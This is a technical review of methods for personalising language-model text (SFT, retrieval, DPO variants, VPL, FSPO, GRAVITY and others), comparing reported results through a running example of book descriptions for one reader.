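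| Study and model | Task | None | Random | Retrieval | SFT | OPPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Zhang and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | Headlines | 15.5 | 11.8 | 12.6 | 17.0 | 17.8 |
| | Scholarly titles | 44.3 | 16.2 | 22.7 | 46.2 | 45.4 |
| | Product reviews | 12.5 | 10.5 | 11.0 | 15.5 | 17.7 |
| | Reddit posts | 10.6 | 11.9 | 12.8 | 11.0 | 12.8 |
| Song and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | Headlines | 14.6 | – | 17.8 | – | 15.2 |
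| | Scholarly titles | 42.5 | – | 44.8 | – | 42.6 |
| | Product reviews | 29.2 | – | 39.8 | – | 29.5 |
| | Reddit posts | 24.7 | – | 25.0 | – | 24.5 |
| Lai and colleagues, Qwen3 4B | Headlines | 15.8 | – | 15.2 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| | Scholarly titles | 41.2 | – | 42.8 | 41.7 | 39.8 |
| | Paper abstracts | 39.5 | – | 39.8 | 40.6 | 37.0 |

Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that OPPU beat retrieval on three tasks and tied on the fourth. Song and colleagues found that retrieval did at least as well as OPPU on all six of their tasks, including two not in the table. In the study by Lai and colleagues, OPPU did worse than the untrained model on titles and abstracts.

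The unpersonalised scores for headlines and titles are similar in all three studies, so it is odd that retrieval halves the title score in one and raises it in the other two. Something probably went wrong with how Llama 3 handled the longer prompts. If so, fine-tuning beat retrieval partly because retrieval was not working properly. All three teams were also testing a new method of their own, and researchers have more reason to tune their own method than the ones they hope to beat. I would not rank retrieval and fine-tuning on this evidence, but it does show that a personal adapter is unreliable even for imitating the reader's writing.

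### When word overlap falls and the judge's score rises

In the study by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, random examples lowered word overlap on three of the four tasks, but an LLM judge, GPT-5, scored the outputs higher on all four. On scholarly titles, ROUGE-1 fell from 44.3 to 16.2, while the judge's score rose from 1.13 to 1.27 on a scale of one to five.

A model that rambles could produce both results. The usual form of ROUGE-1 is

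$$\text{ROUGE-1} = \frac{2 \times \text{words shared}}{\text{words in the output} + \text{words in the real text}}$$

If a real title has ten words and the output has eight, five of them shared, the score is 10/18, or 0.56. If the model then adds 30 words copied from one of the examples, none of them in the real title, the score drops to 10/48, or 0.21. The judge, which was given the person's history and real text, might treat the copied words as a sign of that person's voice. This is a guess, but it could explain how an output can be a worse title and still seem slightly more personal.

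The rise was also tiny. A score of 1 means generic or unrelated, and random examples scored no higher than 1.27, while SFT and OPPU scored between 1.45 and 2.06. The judge's criteria included the person's preferences, but its overall rating was of how likely the person was to have written the text, not how much a reader would like it.

For values, word overlap is an especially poor measure. Suppose the harvest version is the right description for Ana, and compare two other texts with it. The departure version, which leads with independence, scores 0.81, because it tells the same story in nearly the same words. Here is another description:

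> When the wheat ripens each summer, Clara returns to the land her family has farmed for generations.

It keeps the emphasis on family and return, but scores only 0.25. Training or choosing a system for word overlap would favour the version with the wrong emphasis.

People's ratings can also differ greatly from word overlap. In the study by Song and colleagues, the group adapters alone raised ROUGE-1 only from 0.146 to 0.148 on headlines and from 0.425 to 0.428 on scholarly titles. Human ratings rose by 73% and 94%, respectively. Raters also scored CARD's titles 10.5% higher than the titles researchers had given their own papers. But the raters were judging how well a text suited someone else, so their scores don't establish what that person would have preferred either.

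### MIRROR's attempt to get beyond imitation

Lai and colleagues argue that fine-tuned models pick up a person's phrasing at the expense of content. In one of their examples, the article is about updated classics from the clothing chain H&M, and the real headline ends in "(PHOTOS)". A model fine-tuned with extra weight on tokens that seemed personal wrote "7 Ways To Make Your Pantyhose Look Like A Model (PHOTOS)", which copies the writer's habit of adding "(PHOTOS)" but gets the subject wrong.

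Their method, MIRROR, changes what the model learns from. In ordinary SFT, the model always continues the person's real words and has one correct next token to predict. MIRROR instead works like this:

1. The model receives a person's history $h$ and a task $x$, and writes its own draft $\hat{y}$.
2. A fixed copy of the same model receives the history, the task and the text $y$ that the person really wrote, with an instruction to solve the task in its own way.
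3. At each point in the draft, the system compares the probabilities that the two copies give to every possible next token.
4. Training moves the first copy's probabilities towards those of the copy that has seen the real text.

The loss is

$$\frac{1}{|\hat{y}|}\sum_{t} \mathrm{JSD}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid h, x, y, \hat{y}_{<t}),\; p_\theta(\cdot \mid h, x, \hat{y}_{<t})\big)$$

where $\hat{y}_{<t}$ is the draft so far and JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is 0 when they are identical and about 0.69 when they have nothing in common. Suppose the task is to write Ana's review of a new saga, and the draft begins "The brothers". The model might favour "quarrel" as the next word. The copy that has seen Ana's real review, in which she praises the brothers for staying on the farm, might favour "stay". The first copy then learns to make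 "stay" more likely after her earlier reviews, without having to reproduce her sentence.

A variant called MIRROR-F adds ordinary SFT on a few words of the real text, mainly names, numbers and capitalised terms that also appear in the prompt.

MIRROR beat SFT on ROUGE-1 in five of six comparisons, across three tasks and two model sizes. It did less well against the untrained model. An LLM judge scored how well each output's content matched the real text, from 0 to 1. On abstracts with the smaller model, the untrained version scored 0.669, SFT 0.563 and MIRROR 0.671, so MIRROR mainly avoided the drop that SFT caused. On headlines with the larger model, the untrained version had the best combined score for content and style, 3.27 out of 10, ahead of MIRROR-F at 3.13, MIRROR at 3.02 and SFT at 2.88.

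Lai and colleagues also counted how many of the names, numbers and similar words found in both the prompt and the real headline appeared in the output. With the smaller model, the untrained version kept 77%, SFT 45%, MIRROR 39% and MIRROR-F 63%. MIRROR-F had an advantage because it trains on words chosen by almost the same rules. Losing such details could leave a bookseller with a description that never mentions engineering or the harvest.

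MIRROR's stated aim is to internalise preferences, but the hint that guides its training is still the person's own text, which for Ana means her reviews. The model may copy her wording less closely, but it still learns what she would write. All of these tests measure either general quality or likeness to the real text, so none of them shows that the model has learned what she wants to read.

The study also outlines a variant in which the guiding copy receives a summary of the person's writing, while the copy in training keeps the full history. It includes the prompt for writing the summary but reports no scores for this variant. Its closest evidence comes from models without fine-tuning, where retrieved records beat a summary by 0.5 to 1.6 ROUGE-1 points across all three tasks and both model sizes. Retrieval has an advantage here because it gives the model the person's exact words, and the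 score depends on matching them.

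## Training on preferences between texts

Suppose the bookseller shows Ana both descriptions of Clara's story, and she picks the harvest version. The bookseller then has a preference pair, in which the harvest version is the chosen text and the departure version is the rejected one. Unlike her reviews, the pair records how she reacts as a reader. It also includes a rejected text, which supervised fine-tuning lacks.

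### From one choice to a training loss

Most methods of preference alignment start from the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each text $y$ has a hidden score $r(x, y)$ for how much the person likes it as a response to the prompt $x$. The probability that the person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

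The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, which PLUS also uses, gives 50% when the scores are equal. The result depends only on the difference between the two scores. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) points out that scores of 100 and 50 therefore fit a choice exactly as well as scores of 50 and 0. Ana's choice suggests that she likes the harvest version more, but not that she likes either version much.

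The older way to use such choices has two stages. A reward model first learns the scores. The language model then writes texts, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write the kind that score well. A penalty keeps it close to where it started:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the model being trained, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the texts $p_\theta$ generates, and KL measures how much the two models' probabilities differ. A larger $\beta$ penalises this difference more heavily.

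Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. The best possible solution to this problem has a known form:

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

It takes the starting model's probability for each text and raises it more for texts with higher scores. $Z(x)$ is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible text, which isn't practical. But solving the equation for the score gives

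$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

and since $Z(x)$ is the same for both texts in a pair, it disappears when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the DPO loss for one pair:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \left[\log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

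The chosen text is $y_w$ (for "win") and the rejected one is $y_l$ (for "lose"). Each log-ratio measures how much more or less probable a text has become since training began. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the loss still penalises the model for moving away from its starting copy, because it compares the two.

For Ana's pair, both log-ratios are 0 at the start, so the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. Suppose that after some training the harvest version has a log-ratio of +0.5, which makes it about 1.65 times as probable as before. The departure version has −0.5, which makes it about 0.61 times as probable. With $\beta = 0.3$,

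$$\sigma\big(0.3 \times [0.5 - (-0.5)]\big) = \sigma(0.3) \approx 0.574, \qquad -\log 0.574 \approx 0.554$$

The loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.554, and the model now implies a 57% chance that Ana would choose the harvest version. The pair now has less influence on the model's weights, because its influence is proportional to the probability of the wrong choice, which has dropped from 0.5 to 0.426. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, training could make a model's output incoherent.

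The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so values of −1 and −2 would also give 0.554, even though the harvest version would be only 0.37 times as probable as at the start. The lost probability would have gone to other texts, which Ana has never seen and might not like.

### Readers who disagree

If the bookseller trained one model on every customer's choices, the majority would decide what everyone reads. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) prove in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* that a reward model fitted to pooled choices predicts, for each pair in its training data, the share of people who chose each text. Suppose 70 of 100 customers choose the departure version and the other 30, including Ana, choose the harvest version. The model then predicts a 70% chance that any given customer will choose the departure version. This prediction is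 off by 30 percentage points for each person in the majority and by 70 for Ana.

Researchers have tried several ways to make the training personal:

| Method | What represents the reader | What a new reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model per person | A separate set of weights | Enough choices to train on |
| P-DPO | A learned list of numbers | More training, or a shared list until then |
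| VPL | A list of numbers worked out from a few choices | A few choices |
| FSPO | A few choices, placed in the prompt | A few choices |

The simplest option is to train a reward model on one person's choices alone. A reward model can only score texts, so the bookseller would still need a language model to write several descriptions, and could then show Ana the one with the highest score.

P-DPO, the method that Li, Zhou and colleagues propose, trains the writing model directly. Each person has a vector, a list of numbers that the model processes like a few extra words in front of the prompt. Ana's vector is $e_u = e_0 + o_u$, where $e_0$ is common to all customers and $o_u$ is her own offset. If $\ell(e)$ is the DPO loss with vector $e$ in front of the prompt, each of her pairs contributes

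$$\alpha\, \ell(e_u) + (1 - \alpha)\, \ell(e_0)$$

The first part fits Ana's vector to her choice. The second part uses the same choice to train the common vector, which serves customers who have made no choices yet. With $\alpha = 0.5$, losses of 0.554 for Ana's vector and 0.75 for the common one would give a total of 0.652. In another version, each person's vector is a mixture of 10 or 100 shared ones, so the system can learn about Ana from customers with similar tastes.

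Li, Zhou and colleagues first tested P-DPO on ten people who had judged summaries of Reddit posts, but replaced their real preferences with artificial ones. Seven were made to always prefer the longer summary and three the shorter. After training, the model wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the three. An empty summary is the logical optimum for someone who always prefers the shorter text, even though the training data contained no empty summaries. The result shows that the vectors work, but also that a pair records only which text a reader prefers, not how far the model should go in that direction. If Ana always chose the more traditional of two descriptions, training could eventually produce one that leaves out Clara's engineering degree.

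They also tested P-DPO on PRISM, where real people had chosen between chatbot responses. P-DPO and ordinary DPO both received the participants' descriptions of themselves, so any difference should come from the vectors learned from their choices. P-DPO won 62% to 66% of the comparisons, depending on the version. However, the test covered only 76 responses for 20 people, and ties counted as wins for both sides, so two equally good systems could each score above 50%. GPT-4o judged the responses in the role of each participant. A later study had people judge for themselves.

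VPL, by Poddar and colleagues, needs no extra training for a new reader. An encoder network takes a few of the reader's choices and produces a range of likely values for $z$, a list of numbers that represents their hidden preferences. A reward model then uses $z$ to score texts. Training rewards accurate predictions of further choices and penalises values of $z$ that differ greatly from a standard starting distribution.

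Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on artificial users, each of whom always chose the response with the higher score for one quality. With two users, one choosing by helpfulness and the other by honesty, a small VPL model predicted 75% of choices correctly and an ordinary reward model 50%. With four users, the figures were 61% and 53%. The test included only pairs on which the users disagreed. The choices given to the encoder came from the same small pool for every user.

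VPL did much worse on more varied preferences. Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User*, trained it on part of their own dataset, and its accuracy was between 45% and 50% on all four tests, no better than guessing. They were promoting a rival method, but VPL also did worse in the original study with four artificial users than with two.

*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) puts a reader's choices in the prompt. A bookseller could do this with any model, but FSPO also trains the model to use those choices. Each training example contains several choices by one person and another pair that the same person judged. The model learns to make the chosen text in that last pair more probable. After training on many people, it can adapt to a new one without any change to its weights. Eight choices can distinguish at most $2^8 = 256$ kinds of reader, so it matters which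 pairs the bookseller asks about.

FSPO works with DPO, but Singh and colleagues got slightly better results with a related loss called IPO:

$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

where $h$ is the gap between the two log-ratios. With $\beta = 0.3$, the target gap is 1.67. Training widens the gap up to that point and no further, whereas DPO always gains a little by widening it.

The main test used 1,500 invented characters, with a language model judging whether each character would prefer the new answer to one from the untrained model, Llama 3.2 3B:

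| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Choices in the prompt, no training | 63% |
| VPL | 67% |
| IPO | 72% |
| FSPO | 83% |
| FSPO, writing a description of the reader first | 90% |
| The character's true description in the prompt | 91% |

The row labelled "IPO" appears to show results for preference training that doesn't use the reader's own choices. If so, much of FSPO's lead over the untrained model comes from answers that are better for everyone.

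Fifty real people then made some choices and compared answers to 11 other questions. They preferred FSPO's answers to the untrained model's 68% of the time, and to a supervised fine-tuned model's 72% of the time. This is encouraging because all the training data came from artificial people. But nobody saw an answer based on another participant's choices, so the study can't show whether people preferred FSPO's answers because they were personalised or because they were better in general. Singh and colleagues kept to subjects such as travel and avoided questions about values, because a system that adapts to people's values might reinforce their biases.

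### Where the pairs come from

Data on real readers' choices are scarce, and even PRISM has only around five conversations per person. Many studies therefore use a language model to play the readers. Singh and colleagues obtained more than a million choices this way, but their first descriptions of simulated readers were too vague. When GPT-4o chose for these readers, the entropy of its choices, a measure of unpredictability, was 0.64, close to the 0.69 of a coin toss. The researchers then had GPT-4o choose at random whenever a description didn't settle the matter, and add a detail to the description that would justify the choice. Entropy fell to 0.13, which may make the simulated readers more consistent than real ones.

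Another approach starts with two contrasting texts and then constructs a reader who would prefer one of them. GRAVITY is trained on generated pairs of this general kind. AlignX, a dataset built by Li, Guan and colleagues, has 1.3 million examples, most of them from Reddit. Language models rated replies to the same post on 90 dimensions, from personality traits to interests. The researchers picked two replies with clearly different ratings and labelled one as preferred. They then found 16 replies to other posts with ratings like those of the preferred one, and used these real replies as the history of an invented person who had supposedly made the choice.

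One of the main results from AlignX is that models trained on it predicted choices with about 60% accuracy from a person's past replies or choices, and with up to 91% accuracy from a written description of the person. Li, Guan and colleagues conclude that inferring preferences is harder than acting on them, which fits the trouble models have in working out people's values from their conversations. But the 91% figure probably overstates how well models act on preferences, because a language model wrote each description by comparing the chosen reply with the rejected one, so the description partly described the right answer.

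A reader's own texts can also supply pairs. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, introduced DITTO, which combines supervised fine-tuning with preference alignment and needs fewer than ten demonstrations:

1. The model trains briefly on the person's texts, as in ordinary SFT.
2. It writes several drafts for each of the same prompts.
3. The system treats the person's text as preferred to every draft, and later drafts as preferred to earlier ones.
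4. The model trains on these pairs with DPO, and the process repeats from step 2.

With ten drafts for each of Ana's eight reviews, one round would produce 80 pairs. In practice, 70% of the pairs in each batch pair the person's text with the newest drafts, 20% pair it with older drafts, and 10% compare drafts from different rounds. Including older drafts helps prevent overfitting, because training then moves the model away from its earlier drafts as well as its newest ones.

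On emails, articles and blog posts by particular authors, DITTO's average win rate was 11 percentage points higher than SFT's and 33 points higher than that of demonstrations in the prompt. In a study where 16 people edited emails drafted by GPT-4, DITTO led SFT by 12 points. Both tested writing on someone's behalf. With Ana's reviews as demonstrations, DITTO would share CARD's weakness of counting drafts she might enjoy as rejected. It could still be useful if she edited a description she was shown, for instance by moving the harvest to the front, because her version would be an example of what she wants to read. But few customers are likely to edit a shop's descriptions.

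### A better text or a better fit?

To see how good writing can mislead training, split a reader's score for a text into general quality $q$ and personal fit $f$:

$$r(y, u) = q(y) + f(y, u)$$

Suppose the harvest version scores 1.0 higher than the other version on quality. Ana's values add 0.5 to that lead, and the values of a reader who prizes independence subtract 0.5. The lead is then 1.5 for Ana and 0.5 for the other reader, so both will usually choose the harvest version. A model trained on their choices would learn to write that version for everyone.

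Wen and colleagues designed PERPL, their system for rewriting fact-checks, to avoid this problem. For each claim, GPT-5.6-Sol wrote four explanations with the same verdict: one direct, one organised around the evidence, one around the reasoning, and one in plain language. Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, simulated the readers. It saw the four explanations in four different orders and had to pick the same one at least three times. This precaution was necessary because, in a small check, only 59% of choices based on a single order stayed the same when the order changed again, compared with 71% under the three-out-of-four rule.

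When two simulated readers of the same claim had picked different explanations, each of them compared the two picks directly. If each still preferred their own, the result was a reciprocal pair, which gives two training examples with the chosen and rejected texts swapped. A model that ignores the reader can't learn anything from such examples. If it gives one text a lead of $d$ over the other for everybody, its average loss is

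$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[-\log\sigma(d) - \log\sigma(-d)\big]$$

which is lowest at $d = 0$, where it equals 0.693. To get below that, the model has to use the information about the reader.

After this training, the model wrote new explanations, and the simulated readers compared those too. Training on the results let the model move beyond the four original styles. Wen and colleagues also added a term that rewards the model for making the chosen text itself more probable, since the DPO loss only considers the gap. They then measured how often a rewrite both passed a check of its facts and beat the original explanation:

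| Training | Passed and won |
|---|---|
| SFT on chosen explanations | 77.3% |
| SFT, then pairs of chosen and original explanations | 74.5% |
| SFT, then reciprocal pairs | 78.9% |
| SFT, reciprocal pairs, then comparisons of new explanations | 83.8% |
| The same, without the added term in the last stage | 75.6% |

Ordinary pairs made the model worse than SFT alone, and reciprocal pairs made it slightly better. Pairs that contrast a good rewrite with the original mostly teach the model what a good rewrite looks like, which it had already learned from SFT. However, the gain from reciprocal pairs is less than two points, and the same simulated reader supplied the training choices and judged the results.

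A better test of fit compares the rewrite for one reader with the rewrite that the same model produced for somebody else. Three models judged these comparisons. When a judge gave the same answer whichever rewrite came first, it chose the one meant for the reader 75% of the time on average. The figure rose to 83% when the other rewrite was for the least similar reader. General quality can't easily explain the preference, because the same model wrote both texts. However, the judges were often inconsistent, and in the first comparison their answer changed with the order 29% to 37% of the time.

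PERPL's model has only 4 billion parameters, but it did slightly better overall than GPT-6-Astra, which had the same information in its prompt and no special training. In direct comparisons, the simulated reader used in training preferred PERPL's text in 80% of the cases it decided, while the two other judges preferred it in only 55% and 57% of theirs. PERPL also made more factual errors, and 95.8% of its rewrites passed the factual check, compared with 99.1% of GPT-6-Astra's.

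No real person judged any of these texts. The readers' profiles listed age, gender, education, news habits, and how much the person relies on intuition or careful thought, but no values in Schwartz's sense. In one example, a careful reader got an explanation of more than 100 words about carbon dioxide, and an intuitive reader got one of 19 words. Reciprocal pairs should also work for values (Ana and the reader who prizes independence could form one), but nobody has shown this with this system.

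### Eight methods on the same data

In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods on three datasets. All the methods predicted which of two texts a person would choose, so the results don't directly measure how well they write.

| Dataset | Who made the choices | Pairs on which anyone disagreed | Each person's agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
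| P-SOUPS | Synthetic: GPT-4 with six sets of instructions | 100% | 51–59% |
| TL;DR | Five human annotators, choosing between summaries | 49% | 81–87% |
| Personal-LLM | Synthetic: eight reward models | 87% | 33–93% |

Where people disagreed strongly, the methods' performance differed by up to 36%. A reward model with a learned vector for each person, based on the work of Li, Zhou and colleagues, was the most accurate on all three datasets. It beat training a separate reward model for each person by up to 6%, because it could learn from everyone's choices. On TL;DR, the only dataset with human choices, nearly all the methods did about equally well.

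Dong and colleagues explain this with what they call room for personalisation. No system can predict people's choices more reliably than those people would repeat them, and following the majority already matches the TL;DR annotators' choices at least 81% of the time. If the annotators would repeat their own choices 90% of the time, personalisation could add at most nine percentage points. The synthetic readers never contradict themselves, so personalisation can improve predictions of their choices much more. A bookseller should therefore find out how much customers disagree about descriptions before paying for any of these methods.

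Retrieval did worst, with accuracy close to chance. It put the person's three most relevant past choices into the prompt of a 7-billion-parameter model. Dong and colleagues think the model was probably too weak to pick up subtle preferences from examples. Their other experiments used Llama 2, and current models are far better at learning from a prompt. FSPO also shows that even a 3-billion-parameter model can use past choices well if it is trained to.

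The researchers tested methods for new people on Personal-LLM, using 30, 100 or 300 choices from each person. The best method was Group Preference Optimization, which trains a small extra network across many people to predict someone's next choice from a few earlier ones. With 30 to 300 choices, it performed nearly as well as separate reward models trained on each person's full data, though even 30 choices would be a lot to ask of someone buying a novel. Using the reward model of the most similar existing person was barely better than no personalisation. But Group Preference Optimization failed to learn the sharply opposed preferences in P-SOUPS, even with more data.

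The method that was most accurate on average was not the best for every reader. One of the eight readers in Personal-LLM agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The ordinary reward model failed to predict this reader's choices, a separate reward model succeeded, and the model with learned vectors partly succeeded. Ana could be in the same position if most of the bookseller's customers value independence, although one simulated reader is weak evidence.

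Personalisation also made models worse at other things, an effect Dong and colleagues call the "personalization tax". They took a reward model that was already good at recognising safe responses and sound reasoning, and trained it further on one person's choices at a time. On the two synthetic datasets, it became better at predicting those choices, but its scores on standard tests of safety and reasoning fell by up to 20%. On TL;DR, where there was little to learn about individuals, the scores hardly changed. Training on the synthetic readers' choices did nothing to preserve those abilities. Ana's choices between descriptions would also reveal little about accuracy if every description she saw was accurate. A reward model trained only on her choices could come to give higher scores to an inaccurate description, such as one in which Clara moves back to the farm for good.

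## All the methods on one task: book descriptions for 400 readers

The eight methods that Dong and colleagues tested only had to predict which text a person would choose. Dey and colleagues had eight methods write book descriptions for the same 400 readers, which is very close to what the bookseller wants to do for Ana. Their own system, GRAVITY, came first on most measures, but it is less clear whether this was because it used information about the readers' values.

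### The readers and the seven rival methods

Dey and colleagues selected the readers from *Amazon Reviews 2023*, McAuley Lab's public dataset of 571.54 million reviews posted between May 1996 and September 2023. They picked 100 people from each of the United States, Brazil, India and Japan, all of whom had rated at least 50 books. Ana has only eight reviews, so she would not have qualified. The top genres differed between the groups, and included romance and young adult novels in the American group and poetry and engineering in the Japanese one.

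A sample review in the dataset has a rating, text, a user ID and a time, but no age, gender or country. Dey and colleagues cite two classifiers that estimate a writer's age and gender from blog posts, so they probably inferred at least those two details from the reviews. Wrong guesses would have affected four of the eight methods and the LLM judge.

Each method wrote five descriptions per reader, or 2,000 in all:

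| Method | What the model receives about the reader | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| BaseRewrite | Nothing | Prompt only |
| DemoBased | Age, gender, country | Prompt only |
| UserSummary | GPT-4o's summary of all their reviews | Prompt only |
| LaMP | Their reviews of the five most similar books | Prompt only |
| TriAgent | GPT-4o's summary of all their reviews | Three prompts: draft, suggested edits, revision |
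| UserSFT | Age, gender, country | Fine-tuning on their reviews |
| PrefAlign | Age, gender, country | DPO on engaging and dull descriptions |
| GRAVITY | Age, gender, country, personality traits, a paragraph on their values | DPO on pairs about interests, values and personality |

The "Demo" in "DemoBased" refers to demographics. LaMP is the method that uses demonstrations, and it compares the new book's description with those of the books a reader has reviewed.

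Like other fine-tuning on a reader's own writing, UserSFT learns to write reviews, in this case from books' descriptions.

PrefAlign's training pairs do contain descriptions. For each book, GPT-4o received the reader's age, gender and country and wrote two descriptions, one meant to be "more engaging and interesting" and the other less so. For Clara's story, the chosen text might be a lively account of her leaving the farm, and the rejected text a dull one. That pair would teach a model to avoid dull writing but teach it very little about Ana.

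TriAgent comes from Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Abstractive Summarization by Tri-agent Generation Pipeline*. A generator writes a draft, an instructor suggests edits, and an editor carries them out. For Ana, the instructor might suggest opening with Clara's return in August. In the original system, ChatGPT was both generator and editor, but the instructor was a small model with special training. It first learned from good example instructions. It then received a reward equal to the improvement that its instructions produced:

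$$\text{reward} = f(\text{edited text}) - f(\text{draft})$$

where $f$ measures how closely a text matches the wording and the named people, places and things of a human-written summary.

Xiao and colleagues found that training the instructor mattered. On news articles, ChatGPT's drafts scored 44.2 for covering the right names and things. Edits suggested by the trained instructor raised the score to 48.0, but edits suggested by ChatGPT itself lowered it to 43.4. When the task was correcting factual errors, ChatGPT's suggestions improved accuracy but moved the text much further from the human version. Dey and colleagues used an untrained instructor, so their TriAgent lacks the part that improved the original's results on news.

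### How GRAVITY builds its training pairs

GRAVITY's training data contains up to about 1,000 preference pairs per reader, of three kinds.

The 90 to 240 pairs about interests start from the reader's favourite genres. From 382 categories, an embedding model finds the three least similar to the reader's top one. Some pairs compare a favourite genre with a dissimilar one, and others compare descriptions of well-rated books from the two genres. Ana's data, for example, might favour family sagas over computer manuals.

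Up to 450 pairs concern values and beliefs. For each of 150 statements, GPT-4o wrote three pairs of short scenes, with one scene in each pair illustrating the statement and the other contradicting it. In one pair for "Leisure time is important in life", Maria shuts her laptop and goes for a walk with friends, while John works late and calls leisure a waste of time. The scene with Maria becomes the chosen text if GPT-4o has labelled the reader as supporting the statement, and the scene with John does if the label is "no support".

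The last 300 pairs concern the "Big Five" personality traits, a standard set in psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They come from two existing collections of questions, each with answers typical of people high and low in a trait. One question is about how to spend time at a country fair. The high-openness answer is to visit each artist's booth and talk to the artists, and the low-openness answer is to start with the best-rated food stalls.

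Dey and colleagues used DPO with $\beta = 0.3$ to train one model on all the readers' pairs. Training took about 11 hours on two graphics cards. The prompts for both training and writing descriptions include the reader's age, gender, country and personality traits, and a paragraph of up to six sentences about their values.

None of these pairs compares two descriptions of the same book. GRAVITY could learn that someone like Ana prefers a scene about an old custom to a scene about abandoning one, but its training pairs include no choice like the one between the harvest and departure versions. It has to apply what it learned about content to a task where only the emphasis should change. This may help explain additions such as the "hopeless romantic" in one of its descriptions. Every method is also prompted to write a more engaging and interesting description, with no instruction to keep to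 the facts.

### Which method wins depends on the measure

GPT-4o judged the results while playing each reader. Its prompt gave the reader's age, gender and country and a summary of all their reviews, which GPT-4o had also written. It ranked the descriptions of each book by how engaging and interesting they were, then rated each one separately from 1 to 5. In this table, the first-place rates are averages of the four national results, and the other two columns are overall figures:

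| Method | Ranked first | Preferred to the original | Interest, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original description | 0.75% | – | – |
| BaseRewrite | 1.25% | 63.5% | 3.81 |
| DemoBased | 3.25% | 68.5% | 3.69 |
| UserSummary | 9.25% | 72.0% | 3.98 |
| LaMP | 10.0% | 75.5% | 4.16 |
| TriAgent | 7.0% | 73.25% | 3.95 |
| UserSFT | 19.5% | 74.25% | 4.04 |
| PrefAlign | 21.6% | 79.0% | 4.24 |
| GRAVITY | 27.4% | 82.7% | 4.10 |

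GRAVITY leads in the first two columns but comes third for interest, behind PrefAlign and LaMP. UserSFT came first almost twice as often as LaMP, but GPT-4o preferred LaMP's descriptions to the originals slightly more often than it preferred UserSFT's. That difference is only 1.25 percentage points, or 25 of 2,000 comparisons, so it's safest to treat the two methods as tied on that measure.

A method whose quality varies can come first fairly often and still do badly on how often it beats the original description. Suppose one system always writes the third-best description of a book, ahead of the original. It beats the original every time but never comes first. Another system writes the best description for 20% of books but does worse than the original for 30%, so it beats the original only 70% of the time. UserSFT's results look more like the second system's. A bookseller who plans to replace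 every publisher's description automatically should care more about how often the new one is worse.

GRAVITY's rewrites had an embedding similarity above 70% to the originals, comparable with the other methods. A cosine of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the facts were kept, although Dey and colleagues interpret the figure as the share of content that stays consistent.

### The same data with SFT and with DPO

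One further test comes close to isolating the effect of the training method. Dey and colleagues used GRAVITY's pairs for supervised fine-tuning, with the chosen text as the target and the rejected text left out. GPT-4o then ranked the result alongside the other methods:

| Training on GRAVITY's data | Ranked first | Preferred to the original | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 20.25% | 72.6% | 3.98 |
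| DPO | 24.5% | 82.7% | 4.10 |

DPO's ten-point lead over SFT in the middle column is good evidence that the rejected texts help. The lead also makes sense because SFT trains the model to reproduce the chosen text, a scene about Maria and her laptop, which is poor practice for describing a novel. DPO trains it on the difference between that scene and the one about John, which has more to do with what the reader values. Training on GRAVITY's data with SFT gave worse results on this measure than LaMP, which needs no training.

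The comparison between SFT and DPO is imperfect because more than the training method differed. The SFT examples included the reader's demographic details and a scenario, while the DPO prompts also included the paragraph about values. The two methods also used different numbers of passes through the data and different learning rates, which set how much each example changes the weights.

Adding the SFT version also changed the other methods' first-place rates. LaMP's dropped from 10.0% to 4.75% and UserSummary's from 9.25% to 4.5%, but PrefAlign's only from 21.6% to 20.75%. LaMP's rate dropped even though its descriptions were no worse, because a first-place rate depends on which other methods are in the ranking. A bookseller therefore can't compare such rates between studies.

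### What the value pairs contributed

To find out which data mattered, Dey and colleagues removed one kind of pair at a time and measured how often GPT-4o still preferred the description to the original. The rate fell by 10.3 percentage points without the pairs about interests, 8.9 without those about values and beliefs, and 8.5 without those about personality. Among the personality traits, extraversion and openness had the largest effects, while the drops for agreeableness and neuroticism were small enough to be due to chance.

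This is the most direct evidence that information about values improved the descriptions. But value pairs can make up almost half of a reader's training data, so removing them also leaves the model with much less to learn from. Removing an equal number of random pairs instead would have shown how much the smaller amount of data matters.

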